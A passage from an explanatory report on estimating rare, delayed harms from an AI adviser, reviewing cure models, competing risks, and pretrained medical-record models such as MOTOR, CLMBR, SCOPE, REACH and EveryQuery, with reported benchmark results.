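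*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in medicine, where models that allow some patients never to have the event are called cure models. It separates identifiability from the complete survival curve and identifiability from the observed part. The complete curve may be consistent with only one pair of p and delay curve, as it is for the exponential, while the observed part can still fit many pairs. The usual condition for estimating p is that follow-up lasts longer than the slowest possible event takes to occur.

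One example is a leukaemia trial with 261 patients, where the event was death, relapse or failure of the first treatment. Over 7.3 years of follow-up, the last event came at 4.6 years and the survival curve then stayed flat at about 33%. With the same data cut off at one year, events were still occurring at the end and there was no plateau to estimate.

Longer follow-up helps because it shows how quickly new harms are declining. In the fifth year, version A would produce about 80 new harms and version B about 41. But the wait can be long. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, studied 30,743 people with prostate cancer who were followed for up to 6.9 years. Of these, 2,350 had died of the disease. They estimated that the survival curve would take 8.8 years to come within five percentage points of its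 final level, and 16.9 years to come within one.

Those estimates extend a fitted curve beyond the data, so short follow-up makes them unreliable too. In one of the paper's simulations, with 100 patients and short follow-up, the estimated time needed averaged 6.2, with a standard deviation of nearly 20, when the correct value was about 2.1. A developer could use such an estimate to see that one year is too short, but probably not to decide when to end follow-up.

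Knowing the typical delay from other sources can shorten the wait for outcomes. If earlier studies of the same harm put the average delay at 20 years, about 4.9% of the eventual harms should appear in the first year, so 98 harms in that year imply about 2,000 in total. Safari and colleagues use essentially this correction, dividing the naive estimate by the share of conversions that should have arrived by now. But the estimate depends on the assumed delay. With an average delay of five years, the same 98 harms would imply a total of about 540.

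A model might learn from pretraining how long a harm takes to appear if the broad data included decades of follow-up on similar harms. Otherwise, a pretrained model is likely to be better at finding the users who come to harm early, who may differ from those who come to harm late.

### Competing risks

Over long periods, some users will die of something else before the chatbot's advice can harm them. An event that rules out the outcome is called a competing risk. Steinberg and colleagues censor patients at death, and Silva-Resende and colleagues censor those who died of other causes.

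This is a reasonable way to estimate the hazard among people who are still alive, but converting that hazard into a probability can mislead. Suppose older users have a hazard of 0.05 a year for harm and the same for death from unrelated causes. The formula for S(t) gives a 20-year risk of harm of 63%, which would be right only if nobody died of anything else. Multiplying the hazard of harm at each moment by the probability of being both alive and unharmed, then adding up the results, gives the real risk of 43%.

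### Recent methods for delayed labels

Gaikwad's most accurate method in the simulations replaced each missing label with the probability that it would turn out positive, given the user's features and the time that had passed without a positive outcome. The method used the true delay distribution, which the developer of an AI adviser would not have. Gaikwad leaves open when developers could estimate that distribution well enough from censored data.

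Ignoring delay made predictions modestly worse in the one large real data set Gaikwad tested, which covered about 16 million advertising clicks with conversions delayed by up to 30 days. With short observation windows, a classifier that counted clicks with no conversion yet as negatives had an AUROC about 0.02 below that of one trained on the final labels. By 30 days the difference had disappeared. Many of the conversions came quickly, however, so the result is probably weak evidence about harms that take years.

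Waiting can also be worth losing some data when early labels are unreliable. In another of Gaikwad's simulations, labels became more accurate with time, but a fixed deadline meant that longer waits left fewer usable cases. The excess error was 6.8 percentage points with no wait, fell almost to zero with an intermediate wait, and rose again with longer waits. A developer might see something similar with loans, since a debt that looks ruinous after a month may prove manageable after a year.

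Developers can also pay to get some labels early. Gaikwad chose cases where plausible classifiers disagreed and the label was likely to arrive too late, and this worked better than choosing at random. The method could help with harms that have already happened but have not been reported, since the developer could contact those users, but it would not help with a harm that is still three years away.

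SurvICL avoids the censored likelihood by training on simulated cases whose true event times are known, even when the example data it receives are censored. Its predictions beyond the end of follow-up must therefore depend heavily on the delays its designers chose to simulate.

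## Does pretraining predict rare diagnoses better than training for one disease?

Medical records are good for testing pretraining on rare and delayed outcomes because large hospital systems have years of follow-up on thousands of conditions.

### The same network with and without pretraining

Steinberg and colleagues pretrained MOTOR on 8,192 tasks. Each task was to predict the time until a particular code, such as one for a diagnosis, drug or blood test, next appeared in a patient's record. The network summarises the record up to a given visit in 768 numbers, and each task has its own list of weights that help turn this summary into a hazard for each period. A linear probe for a new disease only has to learn one more list of 256 or 512 weights.

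The MOTOR paper tested the model on six diagnoses that were left out of pretraining, including coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. During pretraining, the model could still learn from conditions that often come before coeliac disease is diagnosed, such as anaemia.

One set of tests used the hospital records of 2.7 million patients. About 0.13% of them (3,453) were coeliac cases, which is close to the AI adviser's base rate. Each patient contributed one prediction, at the end of a random visit after at least a year of medical history.

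On coeliac disease, the fine-tuned model had a C statistic of 0.802, compared with 0.696 for the same network trained from scratch and 0.729 for a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees and allows for censoring. The linear probe did as well as fine-tuning on this disease and was within 0.013 of it on the other five.

The gap of 0.106 between the two networks isolates the effect of pretraining, but it overstates the practical benefit. The forest beat the from-scratch network on four of the six diagnoses, so a hospital without a pretrained model would do better to use the forest. The pretrained network's gain over the forest on coeliac disease was 0.073.

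The researchers repeated the experiment on insurance claims from 78 million people. The table shows how much higher the C statistic was for the fine-tuned network than for the same network trained from scratch.

| Diagnosis | Cases, hospital records | Gain | Cases, insurance claims | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coeliac disease | 3,453 | 0.106 | 91,119 | 0.025 |
| Heart attack | 2,815 | 0.092 | 116,085 | 0.010 |
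| Pancreatic cancer | 2,163 | 0.088 | 16,175 | 0.013 |
| Lupus | 3,274 | 0.060 | 90,002 | 0.012 |
| Stroke | 11,855 | 0.044 | 43,338 | 0.019 |
| Fatty liver disease | 22,013 | 0.043 | 666,345 | 0.012 |

The average gain fell from 0.072 on the hospital records to 0.015 on the claims, probably partly because the claims contain many more cases, which makes training on other tasks less useful. In the hospital records, too, the two diagnoses with more than 10,000 cases gained least.

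But the number of cases can't be the whole explanation. The claims contain 16,175 cases of pancreatic cancer, not many more than the 11,855 strokes in the hospital records, but the gain was less than a third as large. The claims also average only 164 events per person, compared with 1,647 in the hospital records. A long, detailed record has more information for a pretrained network to use and more ways for a network trained from scratch to overfit.

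Training a large network on one disease worked well when there were enough cases. On the claims data, the from-scratch version of MOTOR beat the forest, the Cox model and three other neural methods on all six diagnoses. On the hospital records, it beat all of them only on fatty liver disease.

Pretraining also reduced the number of labels needed. With 5% of the labelled data for each task, MOTOR matched a forest trained on all of it. For coeliac disease, 5% would be about 170 cases. Cutting the pretraining data reduced performance much more, with a rapid decline when the researchers pretrained on a quarter of the patients or fewer. Developers who want to use fewer labels therefore still need a very large collection of broad records.

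MOTOR also kept its advantage over other methods on newer patients. In the original test, its best version scored on average 0.053 higher than the best other method for each diagnosis. On the most recent nine months of hospital data, which none of the models had trained on, the lead was 0.076. Performance on newer patients matters for delayed outcomes because a model trained on five-year labels has to learn from people who arrived at least five years ago.

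The researchers dropped most of the censored patients to make the comparison feasible, leaving about four for every case, which limits what the experiment can show about the AI adviser. They argue that this affects all methods alike and so shouldn't change their ranking, which seems reasonable. But the models trained on data where 20% of patients had the disease, so their predicted risks would be far too high for a population where 0.13% do. Someone would have to correct the predictions before using them.

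Second, the delays were mostly short. Half of the coeliac diagnoses in the hospital records came within about six and a half months of the prediction, and only a tenth came more than 4.3 years after it. Some of the patients diagnosed soon after the prediction may already have been having tests for the disease. The results are therefore better evidence about rarity than about long delays.

### Predicting the next code or the time to an event

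Many models of medical records learn as language models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence. Steinberg and colleagues pretrained a version of their network this way on the hospital records. It reached 0.774 on coeliac disease, compared with 0.802 for time-to-event pretraining. Time-to-event pretraining did better on all six diagnoses, and the difference was statistically significant on four.

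The C statistic, averaged over the six diagnoses, was 0.787 for models trained from scratch, 0.843 with next-code pretraining and 0.859 with time-to-event pretraining. Next-code pretraining therefore produced about three quarters of the total gain, and switching to the time-to-event objective added the rest.

The pretraining objective may matter because the next code in a record often comes from the same visit, such as a second blood test ordered with the first. A network can predict that code well while ignoring signs of what will happen in three years. Time-to-event pretraining trains the network to predict, at every visit, how long it will be until each of thousands of codes appears, however far away that is. Even a code that never appears is informative, because the patient went at least until the end of the record without it.

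Jing and colleagues tested this more directly, using records from 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. Their own objective, ORA, trains a model to predict when each code will next appear and what value will come with it, such as a blood test result. ORA divides time into a few intervals and values into a few ranges. For each code, the network outputs a table P with a probability for every combination of interval k and range l.

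If the code does appear, the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability in the correct cell. If the record ends first, in interval c, the log-likelihood is

log(1 − Σ P[k, l])

where the sum covers every value range in the intervals up to and including c. Suppose the network gives a code a 2% chance of appearing in each interval, and the record ends in the third. The patient then contributes log 0.94. This is the same treatment of censoring as in a discrete-time survival model, applied to thousands of codes.

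The researchers then trained two simpler versions of ORA with the same record encoding and network architecture. One predicted only the times, much as MOTOR does, and the other predicted only the next code. They froze all three networks and fitted a logistic regression to each network's features. The AUROC for a first diagnosis of coeliac disease was 0.624 with next-code pretraining, 0.736 with time-to-event pretraining and 0.749 with ORA. XGBoost, trained only on this task, scored 0.650.

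Each of these figures has an uncertainty of roughly 0.035, so the difference between ORA and the time-only version could easily be chance. The gap between those two and next-code pretraining is less likely to be chance, especially since it also appeared with Mamba, an architecture that processes long sequences without a Transformer's attention mechanism. With Mamba, next-code pretraining scored 0.637, while the other two scored 0.739 and 0.744.

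MOTOR itself, trained on the same Columbia records, scored only 0.647 in this comparison. That is 0.089 below the time-only version, even though their objectives are similar. Implementation details may therefore matter almost as much as the choice of objective, at least for this disease.

Next-code pretraining beat XGBoost by a wide margin at predicting death in hospital (0.938 against 0.875) and stays longer than a week (0.842 against 0.773), but did worse on coeliac disease, heart attack and stroke. Deaths in hospital and long stays become apparent within days or weeks, so they are closer to what a next-code model is trained to predict.

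### When 48 patients have the disease

The same pattern appears in *EHRSHOT* (2023), a benchmark of 6,739 patients that tests how well pretrained models adapt to new tasks with few labels. *CEHR-XGPT* (Pang, Park and colleagues, 2025) lists the published EHRSHOT results for CLMBR, a next-code model pretrained on records from the same hospital system, and for three methods trained only on the task. The table gives the AUROC for each outcome. The last column shows the better of gradient-boosted trees and a random forest.

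| Outcome | Share positive | CLMBR | Logistic regression | Best tree method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | 25.2% | 0.814 | 0.704 | 0.783 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 13.0% | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| Intensive-care admission | 4.5% | 0.848 | 0.701 | 0.799 |
| High blood pressure | 13.7% | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| High blood lipids | 12.7% | 0.675 | 0.720 | 0.699 |
| Heart attack | 6.8% | 0.729 | 0.678 | 0.741 |
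| Pancreatic cancer | 3.8% | 0.813 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Lupus | 2.2% | 0.747 | 0.793 | 0.703 |
| Coeliac disease | 1.3% | 0.557 | 0.758 | 0.723 |

CLMBR was best on the first three outcomes, which doctors learn about during the stay or within a month of it. Of the six new diagnoses, it was best only on high blood pressure, the most common. The time between the prediction and the outcome may matter more than rarity. Rarity alone doesn't explain the results, since CLMBR was best on intensive-care admission, which is about as rare as pancreatic cancer.

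The coeliac result is the most dramatic, with CLMBR barely above chance and logistic regression 0.2 ahead, but it is also the least reliable. Shah Lab's *Benchmark Tasks* defines the outcome as a first diagnosis within a year of leaving hospital, and gives a total of 3,899 patients. Only 48 patients in the training data and 13 in the test data had a positive label, and those 13 accounted for 21 positive discharges.

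With so few positives, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.06 to 0.08 by a standard approximation. The gap between the two methods is roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than 0.2. Coeliac disease also accounts for most of logistic regression's average lead over CLMBR, which is 0.042 across all six diagnoses and 0.011 across the other five.

Average precision is even more sensitive to a few cases. Logistic regression scored 0.231 on coeliac disease, far above CLMBR's 0.017. A model could score 0.231 by ranking about five of the 21 positive discharges first and all other discharges at random, and those five could all belong to one patient who was often in hospital.

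Better pretraining closed most of the gap on this benchmark but didn't give pretrained models a clear lead. MOTOR averaged 0.756 on the six new diagnoses, compared with 0.749 for logistic regression. Pang and colleagues' model, which combines next-code prediction with extra training on the time between visits, averaged 0.759 after fine-tuning. It scored 0.668 on coeliac disease, with an average precision of 0.015, barely above the base rate of 0.013.

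Pretraining can reduce the number of events a model needs and still leave it needing hundreds, so these results need not contradict the theory that pretraining helps most when events are few. In that theory, the benefit depends on how many weights are left to fit. The earlier example had ten, but a typical record model has 768 features. With 48 affected patients, a linear probe on that many features also has far too many free weights, unless regularization keeps most of them close to zero.

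Pang and colleagues also ran tests on much larger groups of patients from Columbia, and there pretraining clearly helped. The smallest task, predicting a stroke in the year after an irregular heartbeat diagnosis, had about 1,700 strokes among 48,314 patients. A probe on MOTOR's features scored 0.763, and logistic regression on counts of medical codes scored 0.705. For heart failure, which can develop many years later, at any time after a type 2 diabetes diagnosis, the scores were 0.850 and 0.779. The probe scored higher on all six tasks, by an average of 0.06. The logistic regression used the software's default settings, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

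Whether fine-tuning helped also depended on the number of events. On the stroke task, fine-tuning raised the score of the authors' own model from 0.741 to 0.783. On pancreatic cancer in the small benchmark, where 128 training patients had the disease, it made almost no difference. A version without the extra training on time fell from 0.816 to 0.777 after fine-tuning. The authors suggest that a linear probe may be safer for rare events. This agrees with the evidence from images and small proteins, but the differences here are within the margin of error, and fine-tuning slightly helped their main model on coeliac disease.

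### Cancer three years before the diagnosis

Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test of delay in *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*. They used records from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits volunteers, with about 38,000 cancer cases and 210,000 people without cancer. For each cancer, they hid the last one or three years of records before diagnosis, then tested how well each model could distinguish people who would later be diagnosed from the rest.

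For pancreatic cancer with a three-year gap, a linear probe on MOTOR's features had an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.732 for XGBoost. With a one-year gap, XGBoost scored 0.749. MOTOR's three-year predictions were significantly better than XGBoost's one-year predictions for five of the eight main cancers (breast, bowel, lung, pancreatic and liver). The researchers pretrained this copy of MOTOR on only about 255,000 people, so the benefit doesn't always require millions of records.

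The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because MOTOR used laboratory results and other observations that XGBoost didn't have. CEHR-GPT, a next-code model also in the study, used the same kinds of data as XGBoost. With a three-year gap, CEHR-GPT outperformed XGBoost by an average of 0.035 across the eight cancers, and MOTOR did so by 0.061. The 0.035 difference is the safer estimate of what pretraining contributed.

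The extra 0.026 could come from the laboratory data or from time-to-event pretraining. Park and colleagues report that adding laboratory data to CEHR-GPT made little difference, which suggests the gain comes from the pretraining. But MOTOR filters out uninformative codes and CEHR-GPT doesn't, so MOTOR may benefit more from the same data.

CEHR-GPT's lead over XGBoost was largest for stomach cancer (0.115) and pancreatic cancer (0.064), the two cancers where XGBoost scored lowest. The lead was negligible for prostate cancer, where XGBoost scored 0.942, and CEHR-GPT scored slightly lower than XGBoost for ovarian cancer. The stomach cancer figures are very uncertain, with a 95% interval for XGBoost of 0.536 to 0.759.

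The additional two years of delay lowered XGBoost's score by only about 0.012 on average. One explanation is that the risk factors for cancer, such as age and long-standing disease, are already in the record three years before diagnosis. Another is that some diagnoses were recorded late, so the model may have been recognising existing cancers rather than predicting future ones. Even three years before the recorded diagnosis of breast cancer, the most important features included an earlier non-invasive breast cancer and the absence of a breast, which suggests that some of these women probably had cancer already.

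Training on the outcome itself still worked much better than the simple rules doctors use to choose people for screening. About 1% of participants carried gene variants linked to pancreatic cancer, and the disease was 4.7 times as common among them as in the whole group. It was 15.3 times as common among the 1% with the highest risk scores from XGBoost, which used only past diagnoses. However, the model did no better than a minimum age of 45 for bowel cancer, and a family history of stomach cancer identified more cases of that disease than the model did, though the sample was small.

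### Small tables and simulated patients

Many people who want to predict a rare outcome have only one table, often with a few hundred rows, rather than millions of records. Its columns may not match those of any other table. Models for tables, such as TabPFN, are pretrained on synthetic data to help with this.

Alberge and colleagues tested this approach on 103 survival data sets. They used 40 to design their model, SurvICL, and kept 63 for the final comparison. About 70% of the 63 had fewer than 1,000 rows. Four earlier pretrained models for survival data, including the one by Kim and colleagues, all did worse overall than the Cox model and random survival forests, so pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee an advantage on small data sets.

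SurvICL came first on the main measure, the integrated Brier score, which averages over time the squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and what actually happened. It won 82.9% of its comparisons, where a win means a lower score than one competitor on one data set. The Cox model came second with 71.3%. SurvICL also came first at ranking patients by risk, with 77.7% against 71.6% for random survival forests.

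A win rate counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and it includes wins against weak competitors. On data sets with fewer than 1,000 rows, SurvICL won 84.9% of comparisons and Cox won 77.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two ranked patients about equally well. Cox also had a slightly better average rank for calibration across all the data sets. A researcher with 300 patients and a well-fitted Cox model would probably gain little by switching to SurvICL.

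On the larger data sets, SurvivalBoost, a gradient-boosting method trained on each task, won 86.9% of its comparisons on the Brier score. SurvICL came second by average score. One likely reason is that SurvICL can use at most 4,096 labelled rows, so it ignores the rest of a large table. Alberge and colleagues also cite a comparison on 74 data sets in which pretrained table models used without further training did best when data was scarce, but models with a newly trained final stage overtook them as the data grew. Brima and Atemkeng's results on hospital data were also mixed.

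SurvICL's success depended heavily on the characteristics of its simulated patients. In most of its synthetic data, a patient's features multiply the odds of having had the event by any given time. Suppose that 1% of typical patients have the event within a year and 50% within 20 years, and that some feature triples the odds. Patients with that feature then have risks of 2.9% and 75%. In a Cox model that tripled the hazard, their risks would be 3.0% and 87.5%. The risks are similar early on but differ later because the feature's effect on the hazard fades over time when it multiplies the odds, but stays constant in the Cox model.

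When the researchers kept the network the same but simulated data in the Cox style, a normalised score, where higher is better, fell from about 87 to 77.6. Training the model to predict when observation would end, as well as when the event would happen, lowered the score to 81.0. So the content of pretraining mattered for simulated tables, as it did for medical records.

SurvICL's simulated training data also makes it a poor fit for the AI adviser. The training data excluded every synthetic data set in which more than 95% of cases were censored. With a base rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the adviser's users would be censored, which is well outside the range SurvICL was trained on. SurvICL is also limited to 4,096 rows. It cuts larger tables down to a sample that preserves the share of events, so a table of 50,000 users with 50 harms would shrink to one with about four harms.

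### What separates the wins from the losses

Enough of these studies include coeliac disease to allow a rough comparison. Next-code pretraining beat the forest by 0.045 on the hospital records used for MOTOR, lost to XGBoost by 0.026 at Columbia, and lost to logistic regression by 0.2 on the small benchmark. Where researchers tried time-to-event pretraining on the same records, it did better than next-code pretraining. The Columbia experiment is the best evidence that the objective was responsible, because only the objective changed between versions.

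Pretraining helped most clearly when there were roughly 1,700 to 20,000 cases. With 91,119 coeliac cases, a large network trained from scratch did nearly as well as a pretrained one. With 48 cases, logistic regression matched or beat the pretrained models. The lower end of the range is uncertain, because the studies with very few cases can't measure performance precisely and MOTOR's 5% experiment suggests that a few hundred cases may be enough.

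The benefit of pretraining also depends on the rest of the task data. Gradient boosting outperformed SurvICL on large tables, and pretraining helped less when insurance records were sparse. Using records from a different hospital can reduce the benefit too. When Steinberg and colleagues transferred MOTOR to a second hospital's database, 55% of the features it had learned to use were missing. It still beat the best other method on pancreatic cancer, by 0.828 to 0.748, but the two scored nearly the same on coeliac disease, at 0.628 and 0.625.

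The developer of the AI adviser is in a difficult position, with fifty harmed users to learn from, about as many as CLMBR had coeliac patients. The obvious pretrained model to use is a language model, but it learned by predicting the next word, and the medical results suggest that this kind of training works less well for late outcomes. Text may be more useful than a list of medical codes, since people often write years later about how a decision turned out. But to pretrain a model the way MOTOR was pretrained, the developer would need long histories of many users that record events such as missed loan payments, job changes and hospital visits, and chat logs contain little of that.

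## Why do models that simulate the future miss rare events?

A next-code model can predict an outcome without any labelled examples of it. The model gives a probability to every possible next entry in a patient's record, so it can generate a simulated continuation one entry at a time. Researchers generate many continuations for the same patient and count how many contain the outcome. Not needing labelled examples would help the developer of the AI adviser, who has only 50 harmed users to learn from, but counting works badly when the outcome is rare.

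### Counting simulated futures

*Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Its next-code, or autoregressive, model predicts tokens, which stand for medical events, parts of events or gaps in time. To simulate a future, the model draws the next token at random according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the record and repeats until the outcome appears or the time limit passes. If three of 100 simulated futures contain a death, the estimated risk is 3%.

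A model can use one set of simulated futures to predict thousands of outcomes, and its predictions are often good for fairly common ones. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Comet on the records of 118 million patients. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat models trained specifically for each task. It did worse at predicting later diagnoses in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers don't know why.

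Simulating futures ranks patients much less reliably when the outcome is rare. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, give the example of an outcome that affects 1 patient in 10,000 on average, and a patient whose risk is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. The chance that 100 simulated futures for the high-risk patient contain no event is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For the average patient it is 99%. Most of the time both get an estimated risk of zero, and the high-risk patient gets the higher score only 9.4% of the time. If ties were broken at random, the two would be ranked correctly about 54% of the time, even if the model's probabilities were exactly right.

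Simulating more futures would help, but rare events require many of them. Estimating a risk of 1 in 1,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 events, or about 100,000 futures for a single patient. Solo and colleagues estimated that the published code of Renc and colleagues would need over 1,500 GPU hours to generate 100 futures for each of about 43,000 predictions. At the same rate, generating 100,000 futures for each prediction would take over 1.5 million GPU hours.

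Counting simulated outcomes gets the average risk right but loses information about which users are at risk. If the developer simulated 100 futures for each of 100,000 users, about 10,000 of the 10 million futures would contain a harm, enough to estimate the base rate. But suppose a tenth of the users each have a 1% risk and the rest have none. A model with exactly the right probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.95. Counting 100 futures per user would reduce it to 0.79, and counting 20 would reduce it to 0.58.

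### SCOPE adds up the probabilities

Counting how often an outcome occurs in simulations discards most of what the model has computed. At each step, the model assigns the outcome a probability, such as 0.002, and the random draw reduces it to a yes or a no. Solo and colleagues propose two ways to use these probabilities directly.

The simpler one is SCOPE (Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates), which generates futures in the ordinary way. Let pₜ be the probability that token t is the outcome, given everything before it. SCOPE adds up pₜ over the steps of each future, stopping when the outcome occurs or the time window ends, then averages the sums over all the futures.

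This gives the right answer on average. Among all the futures that share the same history up to step t, a fraction pₜ will have the outcome next. Counting assigns a 1 to those futures and a 0 to the others, while SCOPE assigns pₜ to all of them, so the average is pₜ with either method. A future can have its first outcome at only one step, so adding up the steps gives the model's total risk.

However, the sum for a single future can exceed 1, and SCOPE may then be noisier than counting. Solo and colleagues show that this can happen even for very rare outcomes. In their counterexample, most futures end immediately, but a small fraction q continue with up to three coin tosses, stopping at heads, which is the outcome. SCOPE gives those futures 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the number of tosses. Their average, 7/8, is correct, but the variance per future is q/16 higher than with counting, however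 small q is. Capping the sums at 1 would bias the estimate. For most rare outcomes, the sums should stay well below 1, and SCOPE then always has lower variance than counting.

### REACH forbids the outcome

REACH, or Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards, samples only futures in which the outcome does not happen. At each step it notes pₜ, sets the outcome's probability to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they again add up to one. The estimated risk from one future of n steps is

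1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the discrete-time survival formula again, with a hazard for each token instead of each year.

Suppose a future has three steps, with outcome probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001. The chance of avoiding the outcome at all three is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.999 = 0.996005, so REACH gives a risk of 0.003995, or about 0.4%. SCOPE gives 0.004 for the same future. Counting gives zero, and it would take about 250 such futures on average to produce one event.

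The formula corrects exactly for the distortion from forbidding the outcome. Scaling up the other probabilities divides each of them by 1 − pₜ, so REACH samples any given outcome-free future too often. Multiplying by the probability of avoiding the outcome at every step cancels those divisions and restores the future's original probability. Adding up these probabilities over all outcome-free futures gives the model's own probability that the outcome doesn't occur.

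The same reasoning shows why REACH cannot have a higher variance than counting with the same number of futures. Ordinary counting is equivalent to a procedure with two stages: draw an outcome-free future, then toss a biased coin at each step that comes up "outcome" with probability pₜ. Counting records whether any coin did. REACH draws the same future but records the exact chance that at least one coin would. Therefore

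variance of counting = variance of REACH + average variance due to the coins

and the last term can't be negative. If every future had the three probabilities above, REACH would get the model's risk exactly right from a single future. Counting 100 futures would leave a standard error of 0.6 percentage points on a risk of 0.4%. Solo and colleagues also prove that the variance of REACH never exceeds that of SCOPE.

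But REACH removes only the noise from the coins, and it still has to sample the events that lead up to the outcome. Suppose a certain harm happens to the adviser's users only after a marital separation, and follows half of all separations. If 1 future in 500 contains a separation, there is an 82% chance that none of a user's 100 futures does, and REACH will then estimate that user's risk as zero, just as counting would. The method helps most with outcomes that can happen without much warning. Solo and colleagues call this property spontaneity and measure it by the average coin variance.

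### How much sampling the two methods save

Solo and colleagues tested both methods on 11 outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston, and on 10 of those outcomes at the University of Chicago. The model received the first 24 hours of a hospital stay and simulated the rest. The table shows how many tokens each method had to generate per patient in Boston to keep its AUROC within 0.01 of that from counting outcomes in 100 simulated futures.

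| Outcome | Counting | SCOPE | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely high blood sodium | 51,000 | 599 | 611 |
| Death in hospital | 33,000 | 5,993 | 6,413 |
| Severely high blood potassium | 30,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| Fast heart rate | 24,000 | 27,000 | 21,000 |
| Intensive-care admission | 30,000 | 30,000 | 31,000 |

Compared with counting, SCOPE reduced the number of simulated futures needed by a median of 2.5-fold in Boston and 3.2-fold in Chicago, and REACH reduced it by 2.7-fold and 3.4-fold. The largest reduction was 85-fold, for severely high sodium and very low potassium, where SCOPE needed only one simulated future. That figure slightly overstates SCOPE's advantage, because counting was still improving at 100 futures for the rarest outcomes, which made its score there easier to match. Neither method helped with intensive-care admission in Boston, probably because doctors admit patients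 after warning signs that are already in the simulated record.

SCOPE can reuse one set of futures for any number of outcomes. REACH has to regenerate the futures in which the outcome occurred, but a rare outcome occurs in few of them. Both methods need the outcome to be a single token. Hospital records can meet this requirement with some preparation, but it is a serious obstacle for a language model because there are many ways to write that someone lost their savings.

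Researchers have also looked for ways to estimate the probability of rare language model outputs without sampling until they appear. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) fits a distribution to a model's internal activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce a given token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, where plain sampling is impractical. These methods estimate how often random inputs lead to a particular next token, which is a much narrower question than whether a user will be in debt in five years.

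### Asking the model directly

A model can avoid simulation altogether if its pretraining teaches it to answer questions about the future. In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on questions of the form "does this code appear in this window of time?" A window lasts either for a fixed period of up to five years or until an event such as discharge. They generated the questions at random, without reference to the tasks they would later test.

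EveryQuery reads the patient's recent history and the window, and produces a list of numbers h. Each medical code c has its own list of numbers E_c and a constant β_c. The predicted probability is σ(h·E_c + β_c), where σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. During pretraining, every window therefore provides a yes-or-no label for every code in the vocabulary. Unlike MOTOR, which has fixed time-to-event outputs, EveryQuery lets users choose new combinations of code and window.

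The baseline was an autoregressive model that was trained on the same records and simulated 20 futures per patient. The table shows EveryQuery's average gain in AUROC and how each model's AUROC correlated with the base rate of the outcome. A negative correlation means the model did better on rarer outcomes.

| | MIMIC-IV | Large academic medical centre | NWICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 38 | 100 | 27 |
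| Average gain over the baseline | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.016 (not significant) |
| Correlation with base rate, EveryQuery | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| Correlation with base rate, baseline | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.45 | not reported |

At the medical centre, the baseline did worse on rarer outcomes, while EveryQuery did better. Ten of the 100 tasks there are versions of the same prediction about hospital admission, with nearly identical scores, so the tasks are not fully independent. But Chandak and colleagues also generated tasks at random, and on those EveryQuery's lead grew as outcomes became rarer in all three databases. EveryQuery needed about 1/580 as much computation per prediction as the baseline.

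The gap is probably too large to come only from the noise of counting outcomes in 20 futures. For one stage of chronic kidney disease, with a base rate of 1%, EveryQuery had an AUROC of 0.965 and the baseline 0.617. Suppose again that a tenth of patients carry all the risk, now at 10% each. The right probabilities would give an AUROC of 0.95, and counting 20 futures would still give 0.90. Counting noise can ruin a prediction at a base rate of 0.1%, but at 1% it should lower the AUROC by much less than the gap seen here.

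The gap was also large for some common outcomes. About 39% of intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV left the unit within a day of the prediction, so twenty simulated futures should contain about eight such discharges on average. That is enough for a rough estimate, yet the baseline scored 0.564 and EveryQuery 0.798. The baseline's futures must have had some flaw besides their small number. Small errors may have accumulated from token to token. Each future was also limited to about 768 new tokens, so some may have stopped before a three-year window ended.

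Part of EveryQuery's advantage probably comes from better features. It was pretrained to answer queries about events months or years ahead, a task similar to the time-to-event pretraining that beat next-code pretraining on the Columbia records. Reading the baseline with REACH, or fitting linear probes to both models, would show how much the features matter, but Chandak and colleagues evaluated the baseline only by counting simulated futures. The baseline also won some comparisons, such as predicting emergency visits within a year at the medical centre, where it scored 0.821 to EveryQuery's 0.728.

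### What a model contains and what a prediction uses

A model's features may contain information that a particular prediction procedure, or readout, fails to extract. The clearest evidence comes from applying several readouts to the same model. *PedsFM* (Chanci, Abed and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model pretrained on 65,228 hospital stays of children who needed intensive care. For deaths in the first week, which had a base rate of 1%, counting deaths across 20 simulated futures gave an AUROC of 0.868. XGBoost, trained on the task, scored 0.960, and a linear probe on the pretrained model's features did about as well. The features evidently contained much more information about the risk of death than counting simulated futures extracted.

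Models may miss rare events partly because of the sampling temperature. Chanci and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely tokens even less likely to be sampled. If a model gives death a 1% probability and a single alternative 99%, this setting cuts the chance of sampling death to about 0.01%. Sampling more futures at this temperature doesn't recover the model's own probabilities.

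For abnormal blood tests, the model can output a distribution for the next result, and the share beyond the threshold gives the risk directly. Estimating risk this way beat XGBoost on all four tests, while the linear probe did worse than both. A test result due within the hour is very close to what the model learned to predict in pretraining, whereas a death several days later depends on the child's general condition, which seems easier to read from the features than to simulate.

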